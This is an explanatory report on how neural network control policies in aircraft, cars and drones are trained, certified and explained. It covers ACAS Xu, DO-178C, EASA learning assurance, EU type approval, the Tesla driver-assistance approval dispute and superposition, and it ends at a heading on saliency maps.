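# Transparency and assurance of large neural network policies in safety-critical autonomous systems

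## What is a neural network policy, and what would it mean to assure one?

In robotics and control, a *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. A *neural network policy* is a policy computed by a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called *parameters* or *weights*. Such policies now steer cars, fly racing drones and move robot arms, and engineers have built prototypes that signal when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from other traffic. Where a wrong action can injure or kill, developers, regulators and bystanders want to know why a policy acts as it does and what grounds they have for relying on it. Both questions are hard to answer because nobody writes the rule down. A training procedure sets the weights, which have no labels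 to explain what they do.

### From numbers to an action

A policy is a function π that assigns an action to each observation, written a = π(o). ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses such a policy. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the system's horizontal logic as a table that holds a score for every action in every encounter. Seven quantities define an encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and the speeds of both aircraft. The possible actions are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The policy picks the action with the highest score.

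A neural network computes such scores instead of looking them up. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes a whole layer as V′ = ReLU(WV + B), where V holds the incoming values, W the weights and B the biases.

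Take a toy braking policy with two inputs, the gap g to the car ahead in metres and the speed c at which the gap is closing, in metres per second. It has one layer of two units:

- h₁ = ReLU(−0.1g + 0.5c + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(0.2g − c)
- braking = 1.5h₁ − 0.1h₂

When the gap is 20 metres and closing at 6 metres per second, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared. When the gap is 40 metres and closing at 2 metres per second, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 6, so the output is −0.6, a gentle acceleration. The policy has nine parameters, including two biases that are zero, and a patient reader can work out what each one does. Larger networks use the same kind of arithmetic, but as units and layers are added, it soon becomes too hard for a reader to work out what each parameter does.

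### How training sets the numbers

*Imitation learning* fits the network to an expert's behaviour. Developers record what human drivers observed and did, run the recorded observations through the network, and adjust the weights in small steps until its outputs come close to the human actions. The method requires only examples of good driving, but no set of recordings covers every situation. It also favours any shortcut that lowers the copying error. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an open driving policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, describes a well-known shortcut in which the network predicts the car's next speed from its present speed alone. This works well on the recordings because most driving is uneventful, but it makes the car brake too late when the car ahead slows down. To prevent this, KE:SAI withholds the speed reading until the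 network has learned to interpret the camera images.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the network with a score instead of an expert's example. The network acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and each action earns a numerical reward, such as points for progress or a penalty for a collision. Training raises the expected total E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. This takes a great deal of trial and error, and the learned behaviour depends heavily on the reward, since developers specify what to score, not how to behave. Many teams therefore train the network by imitation first and then use reinforcement learning. In NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), reinforcement learning in a simulator improved a driving model's simulated performance by 48.9 per cent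 over the best version without it.

Unusually, the ACAS Xu networks were trained to reproduce existing answers. An optimisation method called dynamic programming had already computed the table of scores, and Julian and colleagues trained the networks to match it. They therefore had a reference score for every point on the grid, which no driving network has.

### The closed loop and the operating conditions

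Each action a policy takes changes what it observes next, an arrangement engineers call a *closed loop*. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still fail catastrophically, because small errors accumulate. This problem is worse for policies trained to imitate human drivers. If a car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its camera captures a view that careful drivers rarely recorded, so the policy responds poorly and the car drifts further. A close match between a policy's outputs and a log of human driving is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the log does not contain the policy's own mistakes and cannot show whether it would recover from them.

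The situations a policy will meet also depend on where it operates. Developers specify an *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds or airspace for which they intend the system. Most of the domain for ACAS Xu fits on a grid. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) counts nearly 90 million encounter states for each previous advisory. A car's domain might be "motorways, daylight, no snow, up to 110 km/h", and no grid lists every scene that fits this description.

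### Where the policy sits

The classical design for a self-driving car is modular. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and lanes, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. A learned policy may handle just one of these stages. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) describes a test car whose planner is a neural network. The network receives the object list, generates candidate paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and sends the highest-scoring path to the control module.

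An end-to-end design trains one network, or several joined together, to go from sensor data to a driving action or a planned path, so the policy is nearly the whole system. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following vehicle that in 1989 turned a coarse camera image and a laser range image into a steering direction, using a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two designs. Modules let engineers trace a fault to its source, but an error in one module carries into the next, as when a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path. The interfaces between modules also discard information. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" omits which way the pedestrian is looking. End-to-end training avoids these narrow interfaces, but engineers lose much of their ability to trace faults.

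The labels "modular" and "end-to-end" are used loosely. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), many modern end-to-end systems keep internal maps, object lists and predictions, and train them all towards the final driving plan. Swift, which in 2022 became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots head to head, has separate components that estimate its position and detect the gates. According to *MonoRace* (2026), a network trained by reinforcement learning then issues the thrust and rotation commands. *SkyDreamer* (2025) classes Swift as modular, in contrast to its own design, which runs from segmented camera images to motor commands. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) classes what appears to be the same drone as end-to-end. Anyone assessing such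 a system will learn more from what enters and leaves the network than from the label.

### A sense of scale

The standard ACAS Xu implementation uses 45 small networks. Two of the seven quantities select the network, and the other five are its inputs. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 units and 5 outputs, one score per advisory. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 300 parameters. The other five hidden layers have 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750 and the output layer has 50 × 5 + 5 = 255, so each network has 13,305 parameters.

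Today's driving and robot policies are often *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take in images and text and output actions, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters, about 2.5 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. *ScaleVLA* (2026) extends this type of model to 552 billion parameters.

| Policy | Input | Output | Parameters |
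|---|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu network | Distance, two angles, two speeds | Scores for five advisories | 13,305 |
| KE:SAI's driving policy | Two front-camera frames, own speed, optional route points | Planned path | 68 million |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA's in-car model | Surround cameras, recent motion, navigation | Planned path, with reasoning when needed | 2 billion |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, from NVIDIA | Several cameras, recent motion, text | 64 positions over 6.4 seconds, text | 34 billion |
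| *ScaleVLA* | Images and text | Actions | 552 billion |

At one parameter a second, a person could read through an ACAS Xu network in under four hours, but Alpamayo 2 Super would take more than a thousand years. The inputs matter as much as the parameters. An engineer can write down the ranges of ACAS Xu's five numerical inputs, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images that contain a cyclist. A larger policy does not necessarily drive better, though. KE:SAI's policy drove better in one simulator than two earlier Alpamayo models of roughly ten billion parameters.

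### Eight words that people confuse

*Transparency* is how much of a system outsiders can inspect, including its weights, code, training data and test records. *Interpretability* is whether a person can follow how an observation leads to an action. NVIDIA published the weights of its first Alpamayo model but not, as KE:SAI notes, the 80,000 hours of driving data used to train it. Publishing everything would have made the model fully transparent in this sense but no easier to follow. Many writers use "transparency" for both.

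An *explanation* is an account, given to a person, of why the system acted as it did. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually caused the decision, and an unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible. Kenny and colleagues rebuilt the last stage of their planner so that its scores depend only on a layer of named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". In tests away from public roads, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed the stopped-vehicle concept. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place. The explanation was therefore faithful, although the decision was wrong because there was no stopped vehicle to approach. Written reasoning often lacks this causal link to the decision. In the driving models that *CausalDriveBench* (2026) covers, it had little effect on the path.

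*Verifying* a system means checking it against its specification, while *validating* it means checking that the specified system suits the real task. For instance, Katz and colleagues proved that ACAS Xu networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This is *formal verification*, the strictest form of verification, because the proof holds for every input in a defined set. Validation would check whether "far enough" is the right distance and whether the sensors measure it correctly. Confusingly, machine-learning papers also call any held-back data a "validation set".

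*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers often present the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough in its setting. *Certification* is an authority's formal acceptance that the system meets the applicable requirements. Assurance and certification do not always go together. ACAS Xu uses neural networks partly because of certification. The original table needed over 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers already on aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Networks of 2.4 megabytes removed that obstacle, but nobody had certified a neural network for such a role.

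### Readable and safe are different properties

A simple rule for a car is to brake fully if a stationary object is within 10 metres and otherwise hold speed. The rule is easy to understand but unsafe. At 20 metres per second, with full braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it hits the object at about 56 km/h. A network of 13,305 unlabelled numbers that commands full braking whenever the object is within 40 metres is safe for this hazard, although no one can understand the policy by reading them.

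Transparency can expose a policy's fault to a person without making the policy safe. When Kenny and colleagues tested their car near a cyclist, the planner with the named concepts selected paths that would have hit the rider. It lacked suitable input features for cyclists, and separate rule-based safeguards stopped the car. The display showed the "Close to cyclist" concept staying below 1 per cent, so the driver started the tests at lower speeds, but the planner itself remained unsafe.

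The ACAS Xu networks are the opposite case, with some complications. In 10 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues' final networks (slightly smaller than the standard ones) had a near-collision rate of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 events against 1,472, a gap that chance could easily produce, so the networks look about as safe as the table but not safer. But when Boniol and colleagues compared five of the standard networks with the table point by point, the networks agreed with it only 57 to 70 per cent of the time in states that call for a turn. A disagreement need not cause a near-collision, since a weak left turn in place of a strong one may still avoid the other aircraft. Even so, a low average rate can conceal a small region where the network fails, and Julian and colleagues accept that simulation cannot rule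 one out.

Developers and regulators need evidence that a policy behaves acceptably throughout its operational design domain. Drivers, pilots and co-workers need to be able to anticipate its behaviour, because they may have only seconds to decide whether to intervene. A policy can meet either need without meeting the other. For example, a car that stops for vehicles that are not there may never hurt anyone but still confuse its driver. A car that ignores every cyclist is too dangerous to allow on the road, even if its driver knows about the fault and can predict what it will do.

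## What does certification ask for that a trained network does not supply?

Aviation authorities certify software on evidence that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, rather than on the software's past performance. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, sets out this evidence, and both the American and European authorities accept the standard for airborne software. A developer can show that a neural network passes a great many tests and still lack much of the required evidence.

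### One requirement, from sentence to test

DO-178C grades software by the worst effect its failure could have, and this grade is called the *design assurance level* (DAL). Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, Level B for hazardous failures, Level C for major ones and Level D for minor ones. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software 26.

Suppose a ground-warning system has the following requirement: when the aircraft is less than 150 metres above the ground and sinking faster than 10 metres per second, the system shall sound a warning. The designers turn this into a more detailed instruction, which is to compare both readings with their limits ten times a second and set a warning flag when both conditions hold. A programmer then writes the line:

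`if (height < 150 && sink > 10) warn = 1;`

At each step the engineers record which item came from which. This *traceability* lets a reviewer find the line of code that implements a requirement, or the requirement that justifies a line of code.

Engineers write the tests from the requirement, not from the code. At 149 metres and 11 metres per second, the system must warn. At 151 metres and 11 metres per second, or at 149 metres and 9 metres per second, it must not warn. The engineers then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that these tests exercise. At Level C, every statement must run, which the first test alone achieves. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes all three tests.

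Coverage is most useful for catching behaviour that no requirement calls for. If the programmer had added a line that mutes the warning when the landing gear is down, three tests with the gear up would never run it. The coverage report would show that the line never ran, and the engineers would have to find the missing requirement or delete the line.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the developers replace that line with a network and train it on recorded descents, each labelled to show whether a warning was due. They can still write the top-level requirement, but they no longer write the detailed instructions beneath it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that the intended behaviour emerges from the training data instead of from "shall" statements. If the recordings include no descents towards rising ground, the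 network has no instruction for that case. A reviewer might notice such an omission in a written specification, but it is much harder to notice among a million recordings.

A trained network also lacks traceability. A reader of the toy braking policy in the previous section can connect the weight of 0.5 with the closing speed. In an ACAS Xu network, each of the 13,305 parameters can affect the scores in a vast number of encounters, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "turn left when the intruder is close on the right". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) states that the machine develops the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

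Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result means very little. The program that runs a network executes the same short loop of multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Counting units instead of lines of code helps only slightly. Suppose a unit counts as covered once some test makes its output positive. In the toy braking policy, a gap of 20 metres closing at 6 metres per second activates one unit, and a gap of 40 metres closing at 2 metres per second activates the other. These two tests give full neuron coverage, but neither activates both units together, as a 40-metre gap closing at 7 metres per second does. The network's behaviour depends on which combination of units is active. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about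 10⁹⁰, although many can never occur.

Code coverage also no longer catches the muted warning when the software is a trained network. If the network receives the position of the landing gear, and every recording with the gear down is an uneventful landing, it may learn to give no warning whenever the gear is down. The network would store this behavior in the same weights as everything else, so it would not show up as unexercised code.

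### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for *learning assurance*, which covers all the planned actions a developer takes to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and withstand disturbances.

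Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to code, and the right arm runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the model, which makes a W. For a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach, the steps might look like this (the figures are only illustrative):

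1. The developer defines the domain, for example daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. System engineers decide how accurately the network must locate the runway.
2. The developer derives data requirements from the domain. The images must include wet runways, low sun and worn markings, and the labels must be accurate to within two pixels. All images of one airport go into the same set, since otherwise the network could score well in the test by remembering the airport.
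3. The team trains the network and records the data, settings and software versions, so that an auditor can trace any model back to the run that produced it.
4. Engineers verify the trained model on data that played no part in its training. They measure its accuracy and its response to small disturbances, and they estimate how well the results will carry over to new images.
5. Programmers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, perhaps by rounding each 32-bit weight to 8 bits. They must document the conversion and show that it has not made the model worse.
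6. Engineers verify what actually runs on the aircraft. They repeat the tests on the real hardware, check timing and memory, and work back up to tests of the whole system. DO-178C still applies to the surrounding software.

EASA's objectives for the fourth step include a quantified bound on generalisation. The simplest kind is statistical. If the network is wrong on a fraction ê of n independent test images, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is no higher than ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 images, 0.5 per cent errors and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2 per cent. The bound holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter, and successive frames of one video are far from independent. It is also a long way from the usual target for a failure with major effects on a large aeroplane, about one in 100,000 flight hours. Other instruments,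 cross-checks or runtime monitors have to make up the difference. EASA has commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, which it describes as a search for concrete means of compliance with learning assurance.

The W-shaped process restores part of the chain by letting an auditor trace a requirement to the data that represents it, the model trained on that data and the test results, but still not to any weight. EASA therefore also asks for explanations for the engineers who examine the model and the people who use it. Where developers cannot get full insight into the model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

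According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the planned industry standard concentrates on the development process and not on the finished model. The objection is fair, because two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can come from the same well-documented process and behave differently. The FAA instead wants applicants to set requirements for measurable features of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. However, it defines any output inside the operational design domain as intended behaviour and any output outside it as unintended. A car that stops for a nonexistent vehicle while inside that domain therefore shows "intended" behaviour, and only the error measurements can reveal the fault.

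### What the aviation rules cover so far

EASA sorts AI applications by autonomy. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with a person, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). They respond to the EU's AI Act and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. It was due in 2026 but had not yet appeared when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on EASA's progress that September.

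The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly developing the industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status | Learning methods | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not published its responses by September | Supervised and unsupervised | Autonomy Levels 1 and 2 |
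| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds autonomy Level 3 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, Issue 1 | Draft; due 31 December 2026 | Supervised, with no learning after deployment | Up to DAL C, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft |

Reinforcement learning appears in EASA's draft guidance but not yet in the proposed rules or the industry standard, ED-324. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend the rules to reinforcement learning later. EASA (2026) describes the draft guidance as exploratory. EUROCAE plans a study, due in June 2027, of what changes ED-324 would need to cover reinforcement learning. The delay is technical because reinforcement learning lacks the fixed set of examples with correct answers that supervised learning starts from, which an auditor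 can inspect for gaps. The policy generates much of its own data as it acts, and no list of correct actions exists, so the auditor has to judge the reward and the simulator instead. A developer could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy the policy, but someone would still have to show that the copied behaviour was right.

The limit on criticality also excludes a good deal. The ACAS Xu networks were trained by supervised learning on a table, so their training method fits ED-324. However, collision-avoidance software on today's airliners is rated Level B, and the committee has not agreed on any guidance for Levels A and B. EASA will at first accept only applications with no learned components at Level A or B.

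The FAA has worked through a real case with Collins Aerospace, which built a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots in place of an algorithm that needed more computation. Collins submitted the network's design, operating domain, training data and process, and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method by which such evidence could meet the existing requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that authorities can certify learned components under existing processes. But the case is an easy one because the function is Level D, the pilot makes the decision, and the older algorithm can supply reference answers. It offers little help with a network that processes camera images, for which no such algorithm exists.

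### Judging the whole vehicle

European road regulators take a different approach. Under EU *type approval*, an authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and its approval normally counts in every member state. Regulation 2022/1426 extended this system to fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves. It does not require manufacturers to connect requirements to weights. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, finds that the regulation instead confines the vehicle to an operational design domain, tests the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. In a scenario test, for example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van, and the assessor checks whether the vehicle stops in time, whichever component made the decision.

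The UN rules for automated driving, which governments agreed in 2026, similarly combine scenario tests with audits of the manufacturer, a safety case and monitoring in service. Each element compensates for a weakness in another. Passing a scenario test is evidence about that scenario and similar ones, and a developer cannot drive enough test kilometres before launch to establish safety in the rest. An audit checks whether the manufacturer searches for hazards competently, and monitoring detects some of the hazards the manufacturer missed.

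Car industry standards cover parts of this work. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed, which are the more common worry with a learned policy. For example, the camera may work properly while the network fails to recognise a cyclist in low sun. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places both standards under UL 4600, which covers the overall safety case without prescribing particular methods.

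The United States has no equivalent approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the states control testing and deployment. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval is a poor fit for vehicles whose software is continually updated.

### A safety case for a learned component

DO-178C lists objectives for the developer to meet, whereas in a safety case the developer has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. The University of York's 2021 AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its stages run from system safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and each adds a claim with its own evidence to the safety case.

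Take a network that detects pedestrians for a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 16 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, that adds 7 metres. If the camera takes ten frames a second and the network may miss a pedestrian in up to five frames in a row, that adds another 7. The network must therefore be able to detect pedestrians from 30 metres away. The top claim of the safety case is that it does so throughout its operational design domain, and several narrower claims support it:

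- The 30-metre and five-frame requirements are enough to prevent a collision. The evidence is the calculation above, together with brake tests in the wet, which might well show that 30 metres is too short.
- The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The evidence includes counts of images at night, in rain, and with children and wheelchair users.
- The training method suits the task, and the team has justified its choices.
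- The network meets the requirements on data that the training team has never seen.
- The network still meets them in the car, with the real camera and computer, and the car responds safely when it leaves its domain.

This structure makes weak points easier to find, because a critic who doubts the system has to say which claim fails, such as the balance of the data or the assumed deceleration. But an argument written to win approval can easily end up justifying a decision already made. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard. A safety case needs readers with the expertise, access and incentive to challenge it.

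The *Overarching Properties*, an alternative that came out of work by the FAA, NASA and industry, are three properties that any approved system should have, rather than a list of development steps. *Intent* means that the defined behaviour is the behaviour people want. *Correctness* means that the system does what the definition requires under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the system that the definition does not require causes no unacceptable harm. A developer may argue for each property with any suitable evidence.

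The freedom to choose better evidence suits neural networks, because the Overarching Properties do not require structural coverage as such. But the developer still has to supply evidence of innocuity. In conventional software, coverage analysis is a major source of that evidence, because it exposes code that the definition does not require, such as the line that mutes the warning. An engineer cannot separate the parts of a network that the definition requires from the rest, so the developer has to argue from the network's behaviour instead, for example by limiting what its outputs can do.

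### The dispute over Tesla's driver assistance

In 2026 Tesla's driver-assistance software, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now Tesla Assisted Driving, became the main European test of how much evidence is enough for approval. It takes over several driving tasks at once, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible, so it falls outside the regulation for fully automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for the Netherlands through an exemption for technology that does not fit existing rules. The Finnish agency Traficom explains that the applicant must show that the new technology is at least as safe as current requirements demand. EU-wide approval then needs a weighted majority of member states, normally 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the EU population.

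The case for approval is based largely on RDW's own work. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it assessed and tested the system for more than 18 months. It judges the system at least as safe as other driver assistance because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. RDW continues to supervise the cars in use. It also points to precedents, including a hands-off motorway system from Ford that was approved under the same exemption. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) reports that seven other countries had granted national approvals by early October. Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026) reports that Germany's transport minister wanted fast approval across the EU.

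The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which leads the opposition, says that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a safety benefit, and that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It cites footage of risky behaviour on Dutch roads and two American investigations, one of them into cars that ran red lights. According to ETSC, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its European safety file to remain sealed.

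The two sides partly disagree about what the system should be compared with. RDW compares it with other driver assistance, which is close to the legal test, while ETSC asks whether it makes roads safer than they would be without it. A system could pass one test and fail the other. RDW responds to the American evidence by saying that the US and EU versions are not comparable. That weakens the link to the American investigations, but it also prevents Tesla from relying on good American crash figures, and it does not address the footage from Dutch roads. RDW may have strong evidence from its 18 months of work, but outsiders cannot tell while the file stays closed, so they cannot test the most important claim, that the monitoring keeps drivers attentive enough to catch the policy's mistakes.

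A complaint about speeding has already changed the product. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that the approved system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, and that in June a Swedish transport authority recommended a vote against EU-wide approval for this reason. In November RDW approved a reduction to 10 per cent, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the maximum therefore falls from 75 to 55 km/h. Finding and fixing this problem did not require understanding the network's weights, because the speed margin was a design choice that anyone could observe. The EU-wide vote, which Traficom had expected in October, may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

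### Does European regulation move uncertainty onto the road?

Eriksson starts from three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified in 2016: corporate secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of learned systems. He adds a fourth, the behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open environment. He argues that type approval under Regulation 2022/1426 never resolves the resulting uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after sale, which makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment.

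The Tesla case fits this description even though it falls under different rules. RDW approved the system, kept it under supervision and then approved a large change to how fast it may drive. Regulators cannot settle the matter before sale, although Eriksson's criticism might suggest that they should. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) argues that requirements and verification are necessarily incomplete because road traffic is an open world, so engineers can reduce the remaining risk but never eliminate it. Aviation authorities also order changes to certified aircraft after accidents, and in 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose faulty flight-control software was conventional. Type approval does still stop some vehicles from reaching the road. Eriksson is right that uncertainty moves into deployment, but some of it would be there under any regime, and it is more useful to ask how much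 harm it can do before somebody acts.

Staged deployment limits the harm a fault can do. Regulation 2022/1426 at first allowed only small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of each type a year. If each car covered 40,000 kilometres a year, one year's production of a type would drive 60 million kilometres a year. European roads see roughly one death per 200 million vehicle-kilometres, so even cars ten times as dangerous as average would cause about three deaths a year. At the same rate, a fleet of millions would cause thousands. Aviation regulators take a similar approach. The FAA wants AI to start in low-criticality functions and in settings such as cargo flights and uncrewed aircraft, and *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes EASA's support for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

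The argument works only if each stage limits exposure and poor results can stop the next one. Tesla's exemption is weak on both counts. A software update can bring a new feature to a whole fleet overnight, and ETSC has had to call for independent crash investigations and public findings, without which outsiders cannot judge whether a stage went well. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* also points out that once the European Commission authorises such an exemption, it is legally required to take immediate steps to adapt the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to the UN regulation on driver assistance. The rules would therefore begin to change for every manufacturer before EU-wide use had produced any evidence.

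## Why is a large policy hard to explain, and can its explanations be trusted?

Authorities fall back on scenario tests, audits and monitoring partly because nobody can trace a requirement to a network's weights. If engineers could explain what the weights do, they could recover some of that traceability. They can try to explain a policy by computing which parts of the input affect its action, searching its internal values for meaningful patterns, or training it to generate written reasons for its actions. Each method can produce a plausible but wrong explanation.

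### Where the opacity comes from

A concept such as "cyclist ahead" rarely has a unit to itself. The network may spread it over many units, and each of those units may respond to several other concepts. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers but has to represent three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction:

- red light: (1, 0)
- cyclist: (−0.5, 0.87)
- stop line: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit detects the cyclist by multiplying the layer's first output by −0.5 and its second by 0.87, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only a cyclist is present, this gives 1, and the matching calculations for the red light and the stop line give 0. If a red light and a cyclist appear together, the layer outputs their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the calculations for the red light and the cyclist each give only 0.5. This works as long as the concepts seldom coincide. But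 the first output is −0.5 for both a cyclist and a stop line, so an engineer who looks only at that output cannot tell them apart.

Researchers call this packing *superposition*. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) say superposition is why single numbers inside a robot policy have no meaning that a person can name. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. He trained versions of an image-recognition network that varied 300-fold in size and found their units readable at every size, although the smaller versions used coarser concepts. He also estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately.

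Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his evidence comes from image and language models, not control policies. When Ahmed and colleagues tested the units of OpenVLA, an open robot policy, none reliably signalled any concept on their list in new runs. The units may have clear functions that the list left out, so the question remains open for policies. Either way, overlap need not get worse with size, because a larger network has more units as well as more concepts. But there are more units to read in a larger network, even if every one turns out to be readable.

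Units that switch on and off cause a different problem. The toy braking policy from the first section, with gap g and closing speed c, is really three formulas:

- first unit active: braking = −0.15g + 0.75c + 1.5
- second unit active: braking = −0.02g + 0.1c
- both active: braking = −0.17g + 0.85c + 1.5

The two units can never both be off. Within each regime the policy is simple, but an explanation that is correct in one regime can be wrong just across the border. The number of regimes grows quickly with the size of the network. In an ACAS Xu network, the 50 units of the first layer can divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2.4 million regions. Each later layer can divide every region by up to the same factor, so six layers give at most about 10³⁸ regions. This is far below the 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations of 300 units, since five inputs cannot switch 300 units independently,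 but it is still too many formulas for anyone to read. Most large vision-language-action models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their behaviour changes gradually instead of at sharp borders, but it is no easier to describe.

Even tiny policies are hard to explain over time, because their actions change the situations they later respond to. Suppose the toy policy starts 40 metres behind a car that holds its speed, closing at 2 metres per second. The policy accelerates gently for a little over four seconds. By then the gap is 27 metres and closing at about 3.7 metres per second, and the policy begins to brake. If a passenger asks why, "the gap is short and closing fast" is correct, but it omits that the policy's own acceleration created the situation. This difficulty comes from the closed loop and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Policies that take in several past camera frames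 are even harder to explain, because the cause of an action may no longer be visible when the car acts.

### Saliency maps and the tests they failed

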